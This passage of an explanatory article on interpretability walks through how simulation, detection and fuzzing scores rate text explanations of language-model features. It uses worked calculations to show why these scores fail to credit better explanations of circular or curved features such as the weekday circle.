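# Scoring text explanations of features that are angles or positions on a curve

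## Features that are one number and features that are a position

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which together form an activation vector. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. In automated interpretability, they use other language models for much of this work. One model, the explainer, reads passages where some part of the network is active and writes a short description, such as "names of days of the week". A second model helps measure how well the description predicts the activations on other passages.

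Researchers automate the scoring because there are too many explanations to check by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) covers millions of features. Researchers use the scores to discard bad explanations and to compare different ways of writing them.

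The usual scoring procedure assumes that the part of the model being explained has one number per token. That suits a feature like "this text is in Arabic", which is absent or present to some degree. It suits the day of the week less well, because language models represent the seven days as points around a circle, and the position on the circle indicates which day it is. Scoring text explanations of such features is mostly an open problem. The research on circles and curves described below compared activations with known labels, such as the day or the character count, and did not score text explanations.

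### Directions and latents

The simplest part to explain is a neuron, a single unit of the network with a single activation at each token. But most neurons, as Paulo and colleagues note, respond in contexts that can be largely unrelated, so researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a list of numbers with as many entries as the activation vector, scaled to length one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

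A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a long list of useful directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector *x* into weights *f*₁, *f*₂, … , *f*ₘ, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*,

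where each *d* is a learned direction and *b* is a constant vector. Training penalises the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, and adds a charge for every weight that is not zero. The autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million directions, and the training aims for somewhere between 10 and 150 active ones per token.

McDougall and colleagues call each learned direction a latent, and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that supposedly make up the model's representation. Each latent has one direction and one non-negative activation per token, and it may or may not match a feature of the model.

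The underlying assumption is that a feature is a direction with a strength. The direction fixes the meaning, and greater strength means more of the same thing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that this assumption combines two claims. The first is that features add up and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. The second is that each feature has just one dimension. Olah considers the first claim much deeper, and it can hold without the second. A feature can occupy a curve or surface of directions, called its feature manifold. Scaling any point on the manifold then changes the intensity, and moving to another point changes the meaning.

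### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features like this in the openly available language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar directions in sparse autoencoders for each model. They then reconstructed the activation vectors using only one group's latents at a time and plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In one group from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. The months formed another circle, and Mistral 7B had both circles.

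Engels and colleagues describe the ideal circle by giving day number *k* the two coordinates cos(2π*k*/7) and sin(2π*k*/7), which is one seventh of a turn per day. Any day can be number 0. With Monday in that place, the formula gives:

| Day | *k* | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
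| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

These are values from trigonometry for a perfect circle of radius one, and no real model will match them to two decimals.

Engels and colleagues define a feature with *d* dimensions as a function that assigns a vector of *d* numbers to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on that set. The weekday feature has two dimensions. It does well on their tests for whether a feature is truly multi-dimensional, meaning that it can't be split into smaller features that are independent or never occur together. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle when they do sums with dates.

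Although *k* alone identifies the day, two numbers are useful because *k* is difficult to recover from the activation vector. Reading along a single direction gives the cosine of the angle between the day and that direction. The cosine falls for half a turn and then rises again, so on a complete circle every reading except the highest and the lowest belongs to two different points. In the table, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday.

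With only seven points, choosing a better direction avoids the ties. The second coordinate gives seven different readings, but their order from highest to lowest is Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Tuesday and Wednesday are 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle, and trigonometry shows that no other direction gives a larger minimum gap. So a single direction can at best tell the days apart in a scrambled order, with little tolerance for noise. Using *k* directly as the scale puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Two directions together avoid both problems because the two coordinates fix the angle.

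### Is it really a circle?

These features are roughly circular, but two-dimensional plots leave out some of their shape. Engels and colleagues found that the circle usually appears in the second and third principal components, while the first tracks intensity and shows up as the circle's radius, so they suggest thinking of the full shape as a cone. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, scaled the Mistral 7B weekday vectors to length one and plotted them in three dimensions. The loop rises and falls along the third dimension, which a view from above hides.

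The tokens for the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, and it is harder to tell whether anything lies between them. Olah had suggested that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues saw this kind of movement in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the point towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

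Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, have since tested this much more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock hours and all seven days. Clock time did shift the points in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far. Nearly all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with no meaning yet found for the arcs between them.

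Gupta and colleagues do not call the circular arrangement spurious, and seven points at the corners of a heptagon still need two numbers each. The explanation "the days of the week, in cyclic order" fits their evidence, but "a continuous clock running through the week" goes beyond it. They also point out that weekdays take only seven discrete values, so their finding may not carry over to features such as colour.

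### A count on a bent curve

The second running example has no such gaps in its subject matter and does not close on itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the line character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150.

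The 150 averages trace a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of its variance, and in the first three it resembles a helix. Ten latents cover the curve, each active over one stretch of it.

Here a single direction predicts the count surprisingly well. A linear probe, which is a direction fitted to predict the count, reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This is possible because the curve is open, so it can advance steadily in one direction while winding in the others. Modell and colleagues give the simplest case, an arc in which one coordinate is proportional to the quantity and a second only keeps the vector at length one. A closed loop can't work this way, because any coordinate that rises along it must come back down. Gurnee and colleagues stress, however, that a good linear probe does not mean the counts lie along a line.

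Although one direction can carry the count, the curve takes up six dimensions, which Gurnee and colleagues explain as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, and a straight line would leave different counts too hard to distinguish. Bending the curve through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable without taking up too much room. Modell and colleagues add that later layers can read more from a bent curve. Their construction uses *p* + 2 dimensions to let linear readings recover any polynomial of order *p* in the quantity.

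The weekday circle and the character-count curve each have two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on the shape, which is one for both. The subspace dimension is how many directions it takes to contain the shape, which is two for the ideal circle and about six for the curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write the relation as *m*(θ) = γ(θ)*V* + *b*, where θ is the intrinsic coordinate, *V* lists the directions of the subspace, *b* is an offset, and γ converts θ into coordinates in the subspace. For the weekdays, θ is the angle and γ(θ) is the pair (cos θ, sin θ). The usual picture of a feature, one direction with a strength, is the special case in which the shape is a straight ray.

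Nobody knows how common curved features are. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, age, temperature and colour, but they had picked these concepts in advance for varying continuously. Engels and colleagues searched without a preset list of concepts and said they did not understand why they had found so few interpretable examples.

### Presence and position

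Modell and colleagues write each feature's contribution to the activation vector as ρ*v*. The number ρ, which is never negative, is the feature's presence, meaning how strongly it appears. The vector *v*, which has length one, is the feature's position and represents the value it takes. For an ordinary one-direction feature, *v* is fixed, so only ρ varies. For the weekdays, *v* moves around the loop.

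Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built this split into a tool, the block-sparse featurizer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its learned directions come in small groups, or blocks, and each block switches on or off as a whole. A block provides two quantities, whereas a single latent in a sparse autoencoder provides only one. The length (norm) of the block's coordinate vector gives the presence, as a latent's activation does, and the coordinates themselves give the position.

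Suppose a block with two directions holds the weekday circle, and its coordinates are (−0.67, 2.92) at one token and (−0.22, 0.97) at another. Both points sit at about 103°, but their lengths are about 3 and 1, so the first is a strong Wednesday and the second a weak one. If we replace the block with a single direction that points at Tuesday, the strong Wednesday has a value of 1.87 along it, and so does a Tuesday of length 1.87. We therefore can't recover the day and the strength from that one number.

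The axes that training produces for a block are arbitrary, because rotating the block's directions and adjusting the coordinates to match leaves its contribution unchanged. An angle of 103° therefore means Wednesday only after someone has chosen the angle for Monday and the direction in which the days advance. Fel and colleagues choose axes by applying principal component analysis to each block's contributions, then read the coordinates along those axes.

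The evidence comes from vision models. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation and represented their orientation as a position. In DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had sixteen available. Blocks in language models may not behave as neatly.

For the weekday circle, Gupta and colleagues found some evidence that length and angle can vary separately. They wrote sentences that hedge between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and read the activation at the full stop. As the hedging approached an even split, the points moved inwards, ending 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was definite about one day. The points mostly stayed at the angle of one day or the other instead of moving along the arc between them.

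Length and angle are harder to measure in natural text. Gupta and colleagues collected web excerpts that end in a weekday and found that points for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of that scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. When they swapped each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven points, the scatter fell to 0.23. A length or an angle measured from a fixed centre therefore partly reflects the surrounding text, and that shift has to be removed before explanations can be scored against the weekday alone.

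## How simulation scoring works and where it fixes one number per token

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published the standard scoring procedure in May 2023, before most of the evidence for circles and curves appeared. Engels and colleagues described the weekday circle the following year. Bills and colleagues designed the procedure for neurons, which have exactly one activation at each token, and nearly every step depends on having that single number.

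Besides the explainer, the procedure uses a subject model, which contains the neuron, and a simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the much larger GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

### Choosing texts and writing an explanation

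OpenAI first ran the subject model over 50,000 texts and kept the 20 where the neuron was most active. A neuron has an activation at every token, so finding these texts requires a rule for comparing whole texts. In a later version of the method, developed at the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*) rank texts by the neuron's largest activation at any token.

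This is the first place where the procedure assumes one number per token. Vectors, unlike single numbers, have no order from low to high, so two points on the weekday circle can differ without either being larger. A researcher could rank texts by the length of the vector instead, which would find texts where the feature is strongly present but wouldn't ensure that they cover different positions.

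Ranking by top activation is a problem even for ordinary neurons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. In sparse autoencoders, Paulo and colleagues similarly found that explanations written from a latent's top examples were concise and specific but did worse on texts where the latent was weakly active. Their pipeline therefore shows the explainer 40 examples from a broader range of activations.

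The method then rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The neuron's largest activation becomes 10, and anything at or below zero becomes 0. If the largest activation is 5.0, for example, an activation of 2.0 becomes 4. The explainer receives each text as a list of tokens with their rescaled activations, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

The scale suits presence, which runs from absent at the bottom to strongest at the top. A position such as a day of the week has no natural place on it, because Wednesday isn't more or less than Monday.

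Some neurons don't fit it well either. Choi and colleagues studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. They collected the texts with the most positive and the most negative activations and described each set separately. For one neuron, the most negative texts were about the Pacific Northwest, and several of the most positive ones mentioned something eastern. Describing the two sets separately produces two descriptions with two scores, and neither score tests whether west and east are opposite ends of the same scale.

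### Predicting an activation for each token

The simulator then receives the explanation and some texts, but not the real activations. Its instructions state that activations range from 0 to 10 and are mostly 0, and the prompt includes a few worked examples for other neurons. In the new text, the word "unknown" follows each token where its activation would normally appear.

Language models assign a probability to every token that could come next. At each "unknown", OpenAI's method takes the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "10", rescales them to add up to one, and uses them to calculate a weighted average of the eleven numbers. This average, the expected value, is the predicted activation. If the simulator puts 60% on 0, 10% on 5 and 30% on 8, the prediction is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.9. One pass through the prompt gives a prediction for every token. A slower version uses a separate prompt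 for each token.

The simulator thus has one slot per token, and the possible answers are the integers from 0 to 10. Taking the expected value also assumes that averaging two answers makes sense. If the simulator assigns a probability of one half each to 0 and 10, the prediction is 5, the same as if it were certain of 5. That is a reasonable compromise for a strength, but not for a day of the week. If days are numbered 0 to 6 from Monday, the average of Sunday and Monday is Thursday, on the opposite side of the circle.

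Later simulators still predict one number per token. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to output a whole number from 0 to 10 directly for each token, which allowed a much shorter prompt.

### Correlating the predictions with the real activations

The texts used for scoring have to be chosen separately. A neuron is inactive most of the time, so a small random sample may contain little activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine texts where the neuron is highly active with texts drawn at random. Choi and colleagues use 20 top texts and 5 random ones, none of which are shown to the explainer. The random texts are meant to penalise explanations that are too broad.

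The method pools the tokens of all these texts into one long list. Let *a*ₜ be the real activation at token *t*, *s*ₜ the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* their averages over the list. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*s*ₜ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ₜ − *s̄*)²]

The numerator is large when the real and simulated activations are above average at the same tokens. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activations over five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 1, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The numerator is 30 and the denominator is √(12 × 80), or about 31, so the score is 0.97. It is slightly below 1 because the simulator missed the weak activation at the last token.

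*r* stays the same if we double all the predictions or add 3 to each, because it depends only on the pattern of highs and lows. The simulator can therefore use its 0 to 10 scale even though the neuron has its own units. But the formula needs *a*ₜ and *s*ₜ to be single numbers. With two or more numbers per token, a researcher has to decide how to combine them, and the standard procedure includes no rule for doing so.

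OpenAI also devised a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which measures whether the simulated activations could stand in for the real ones inside the network. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)), *m*(*x*))] / E[AvgJSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = μ), *m*(*x*))].

Here *m*(*x*) is the subject model's next-token probabilities throughout a text *x*. *m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)) is those probabilities when simulated activations replace the real ones of neuron *n*, and *m*(*x*, *n* = μ) is the probabilities when the neuron's average activation μ replaces them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. AvgJSD averages it over the tokens of a text, and E averages over texts. A score of 1 means that using the simulated activations leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 means that the simulation does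 no better than the constant μ.

Ablation scoring is closer to what researchers want to know, but it requires extra runs of the subject model, which take a lot of compute. OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy and mostly used that. Ablation scoring also replaces one number per token with another, but the underlying idea of checking an explanation by intervening on the network doesn't require a single number per token.

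### What OpenAI found

Most explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2, less than 1% of the total, had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and OpenAI noted that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply for larger subject models. One likely reason for the low scores is that many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated contexts.

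To get around this, OpenAI searched for directions that were easier to explain. It started with a random direction, generated an explanation, and adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations, which were held fixed. It then repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. However, the search considered one direction at a time, so it could not have found a circle.

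### Why one number was a natural choice

A neuron has one activation per token, so the procedure uses one number per token. It fits sparse autoencoder latents even better, because the simulator's instructions were already written for activations that are never negative and mostly zero.

Choi and colleagues made the assumption explicit by defining a feature of the model under study as "any function from its representation to the real numbers". This definition includes neurons, latents and nonlinear features, but each must return a single real number. The weekday feature, as Engels and colleagues define it, returns two, so it doesn't qualify, although each of its coordinates would separately.

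A single correlation is also easy to use. It puts a neuron whose activations peak at 0.5 on the same scale as one that peaks at 50, and it lets researchers rank explanations. Choi and colleagues generated many candidate explanations for each neuron and kept the one that scored highest. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best-scoring one was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". They described all 458,752 neurons of this type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, at about five cents each. On a small subset, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and human ones 0.55.

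### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute when there are millions of latents, so Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less. They use an explanation to sort texts into those that activate a latent and those that don't. In detection, a language model called the scorer reads the explanation and some texts, then picks out the texts that should activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the latent is active on those tokens.

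EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, described the setup in an earlier post. For detection, the team sorted activating texts by strength into ten equal bands and drew five from each, then added 20 random texts where the latent was inactive. For fuzzing, they drew seven activating texts from each band, marking the active tokens in five and inactive tokens in the other two. The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative ones.

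Detection and fuzzing cost far less than simulation. For 100,000 latents with 100 texts each, and Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost about $3,600 in one pass per text, or $18,700 token by token. The one-pass method also needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't release.

Both tests still start from the latent's single activation, but they apply a threshold and keep only whether the latent is active. This discards the activation's strength and would also discard a position. Two other tests from the same paper replace the scorer's answer with text probabilities or a measure of similarity between texts, but they also sort texts into active and inactive. A fifth test uses interventions instead.

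Paulo and colleagues argue that little is lost, because a latent is inactive on almost all text and a predictor that gets only "active" or "inactive" right could already capture most of the variance. That is plausible for a latent whose activations mean more or less of one thing. The argument doesn't apply to a feature whose value changes meaning while it is active, because an explanation of that feature has to account for the variation among active tokens.

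Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to the two-way split even for ordinary latents. They point out that it doesn't test whether an explanation can tell high activations from low ones. This problem affects Paulo and colleagues' main comparisons, since the scorer never has to predict how strong an activation is. Zhang and Wang also worry that a random sample of text may contain no positive examples of a rare latent, such as one active on 0.01% of tokens. Paulo and colleagues' main comparisons avoid this problem because they used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent.

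Detection and fuzzing scores correlate fairly well with simulation scores and with human ratings. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations against texts. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

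### How stable the scores are

Several recent studies have examined whether these scores are reliable enough to compare explanations or autoencoders. All of them covered only units with a single activation per input, such as neurons and latents, which are the kind of target the scoring was built for.

The choice of Pearson correlation is well supported. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applied two sanity checks to 18 ways of comparing explanations with activations. The checks test whether a score responds properly when the labels for a concept have gaps or contain extra, wrong entries. Only five methods passed, including Pearson correlation but not balanced accuracy.

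Even a sound scoring formula can give unstable results when the texts and models used with it change. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment and varied one choice at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the explanation. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they included purity, which measures whether high activations occur only with the concept in the explanation.

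Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each latent as conditions change. A value near 1 means each latent keeps its score across conditions. When the value is near 0, the score depends so much on the conditions that it hardly identifies the latent, and estimates can be slightly negative. They generally treat values under 0.5 as poor and those of at least 0.75 as good. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

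| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The random draw is the most troubling row, because it should not affect the scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, it accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Most of this variation was not visible in average scores. For instance, Pythia-160M's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

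Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because a latent for programming terms should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the researchers saw the same instability between the Pile and C4, which they treat as similar collections of general web text.

Simulation scoring did better in the bottom row. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning barely affected the score when the texts stayed the same. Scoring two explanations of the same latent on identical texts is therefore a much safer way to tell which is better than comparing scores from separate runs. Fuzzing did badly here, even though it matched human ratings well in Paulo and colleagues' study.

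Van der Ben and colleagues used only one scorer and one layer per model, and they call their variance shares approximate. They recommend repeating the random draw several times and reporting how much the scores vary before drawing conclusions about an autoencoder.

### Scoring well without the explanation

A score can be stable without depending on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested simple rules that have no access to the explanation and use only how the test examples were constructed. The largest test used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their explanations. For 500 randomly chosen latents from GPT-2 small, the language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens reached 0.969.

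Counting works because the software marks tokens differently in positive and negative examples. In positive examples, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the text. In negative examples, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average positive example. Negative examples therefore have 3.6 marks on average and positive ones 1.9, although Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes the proportions as the same.

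Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Chen also gave the rule the number of marks on negative examples. A version of the rule without that number still reached 0.902 on another 500 latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The result was inconclusive on a much smaller set from Gemma-2-2B.

Simulation data has similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia's stored snippets for GPT-2 small are centred on the token with the highest activation, so predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 without any knowledge of what the latent represents.

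Chen also examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's original release. GPT-4's simulations had an average score of 0.160. Giving every token in a text that text's true average activation would score 0.288, even though this can't distinguish one token from another. Nobody could use it as a real shortcut, because it requires the true activations, but it does show how much of a top-and-random score can come from recognising the right texts. The simulation score splits into two parts accordingly:

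*r* = *r*ᵥᵥ √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*ᵦ η η̂

In this formula, *r*ᵥᵥ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and *r*ᵦ is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. Naming the right topic can legitimately raise the between-text part of the score. Only *r*ᵥᵥ measures how well the explanation picks out tokens, and Chen recommends reporting it separately.

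There is less evidence that language models exploit these cues. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing examples so that the marks gave no clue to the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. A preregistered test did not show that centring snippets changes which latents rank highest, although with 49 latents and one scorer it could have missed an effect. Chen concludes that the level of a score on this data is weak evidence of how good the explanation is, but published rankings have not been shown to be wrong.

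Simulation scores do depend on the explanation when the data is prepared more carefully. Chen cut longer passages at random points so that the peak could fall anywhere, and compared each latent's real explanation with a shuffled one. With the real explanations, the correlations were modest but clearly higher than with the shuffled ones. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. The openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.194 and 0.019.

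Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score alone doesn't show whether a latent has no coherent pattern to explain or has one that the explainer missed. If a feature has several dimensions, a low score could also mean that the explanation is correct but the one number it has to predict carries only part of what it describes.

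## What the standard score gives an explanation of the weekday circle

One explanation of the weekday feature is "days of the week", and another is "the day's place on a seven-day circle". The second includes everything in the first and also describes how the days are arranged, so a good score should rank it higher.

The scores below are calculated for an ideal circle, not measured from a model. The circle has radius one, Monday is day 0, and each day's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. The calculations assume that all seven days are equally common, that the surrounding text has no effect, that tokens other than weekdays sit at the centre of the circle, and that each simulator predicts as well as its explanation allows.

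To score either explanation with the Pearson correlation, a researcher first has to turn the feature's two numbers per token into one. None of the several natural ways to do this ranks the two explanations correctly.

### Using the length of the vector

The vector's length is 1 at every weekday token and 0 everywhere else. A simulator given the explanation "days of the week" predicts a high value for weekdays and zero for other tokens, which gives a correlation of 1. The circle explanation leads to the same predictions, and so the same score, because every point on the circle is equally far from the centre.

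Scoring the explanations on weekday tokens alone doesn't separate them, because the real value is always 1 on those tokens. It therefore has no variance, and the correlation formula divides zero by zero.

In real models the length does vary, for instance when a sentence hedges between two days. The correlation is then defined, but it measures how well an explanation predicts whether a weekday is present, regardless of which day it is. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's point to many combinations of radius and angle and recorded which day the model then favoured as its answer. The results suggest that the model uses the angle to determine the day, and the length leaves out the angle.

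Length has the advantage of staying the same however we rotate the axes. Any other single number with this property must be a function of the length, because a rotation can move any point on the circle to any other. So someone has to choose a direction to get a number that contains information about the day.

### Using one axis

Suppose the feature's value is read along an axis at angle φ, which gives cos(2π*k*/7 − φ) for day *k*. The explanation "days of the week" gives the simulator no reason to predict different values for different days, so its score is undefined on weekday tokens alone. With other tokens included, the score is exactly 0, because the seven weekday readings average zero and the reading on the other tokens is also zero.

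A simulator given the circle explanation could predict readings along an axis, but it would have to guess which axis. If its guess is off by an angle δ, the correlation on weekday tokens is cos δ. A correct guess scores 1, a perpendicular axis scores 0, and the correct axis with its direction reversed scores −1. The average score over all directions is 0, so the better explanation again gains nothing on average.

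This doesn't depend on the simulator predicting cosines. For any set of predictions, let *r*꜀ be the correlation with the cosine coordinate and *r*ₛ the correlation with the sine coordinate. The correlation with an axis at angle φ is then

*r*(φ) = *r*꜀ cos φ + *r*ₛ sin φ,

which averages to zero over a full turn. For an ordinary neuron, van der Ben and colleagues interpret a score of 0 as no better than chance and −1 as inverse prediction. Neither reading is safe here, because the same predictions can receive either score depending on the axis.

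The researcher could specify the axis in the explanation, as in "highest on Monday, lowest on Thursday and Friday". This would score close to 1, but it would explain the researcher's axis, not the circle. Principal component analysis can't determine which axis to use, because it ranks axes by variance and all axes of a perfect circle have the same variance.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such ties. It studies word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. It proves that if the association between two words in a cycle depends only on how far apart they are in the cycle, as is roughly true of the months, the principal components come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with equal variance. The months fit this pattern in word embeddings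 trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

### Using the day number as the prediction

A simulator that can identify the day's place on the circle might output the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. These numbers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Each coordinate of the circle has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71.

For the cosine axis, multiplying each day number by its coordinate and adding up the seven products gives −3.5. The covariance is therefore −0.5, and

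*r* = −0.5 / (2 × 0.71) = −0.35.

For the sine axis, the sum is −7.27 and the covariance is −1.04, so *r* = −0.73. The correlation is negative because the sine coordinate is positive from Tuesday to Thursday and negative from Friday to Sunday.

A simulator that identifies every day correctly scores −0.35 on the cosine axis and −0.73 on the sine axis. Reversing both axes would change these scores to 0.35 and 0.73. Numbering the days from Sunday instead of Monday changes the original scores to −0.79 and −0.18, although the simulator still identifies every day correctly. Even on the most favourable axis, it scores only 0.81.

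### Using one axis without its negative half

Sparse autoencoder latents are never negative, so it is more realistic to keep the positive readings along an axis and set the rest to zero. On the cosine axis, Monday has an activation of 1, Tuesday and Sunday have 0.62, and the other four days have 0. Suppose half the tokens in the scoring texts are weekdays.

"Days of the week" leads the simulator to predict one positive value for all weekdays and zero for other tokens. Chen derives the correlation for a similar yes-or-no rule, one that always picks the middle token of a text. The same algebra works for any yes-or-no prediction:

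*r* = (μ₁ − μ₀) √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / σ.

Here *p* is the share of tokens where the prediction is "yes", μ₁ and μ₀ are the average real activations at the "yes" and "no" tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the real activations. In this example, *p* is 0.5, μ₁ is 0.321, μ₀ is 0 and σ is 0.318, so the score is 0.50. Other choices of axis give scores between 0.49 and 0.51.

The vague explanation thus scores about 0.50 for a latent that is inactive on four of the seven weekdays. This is high compared with the 0.160 that GPT-4's simulations averaged on Chen's sample of OpenAI neurons. The circle explanation also scores 0.50 if the simulator lacks the axis and treats all weekdays alike. The explanation with the highest score, "Monday and the days next to it", doesn't mention the circle. It scores 0.97 with a simulator that answers "yes" for those three days and "no" for everything else.

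The vague explanation's score also depends on the mix of texts. When the real activation is zero at every "no" token, Chen's formula simplifies to

*r* = √((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + κ²)),

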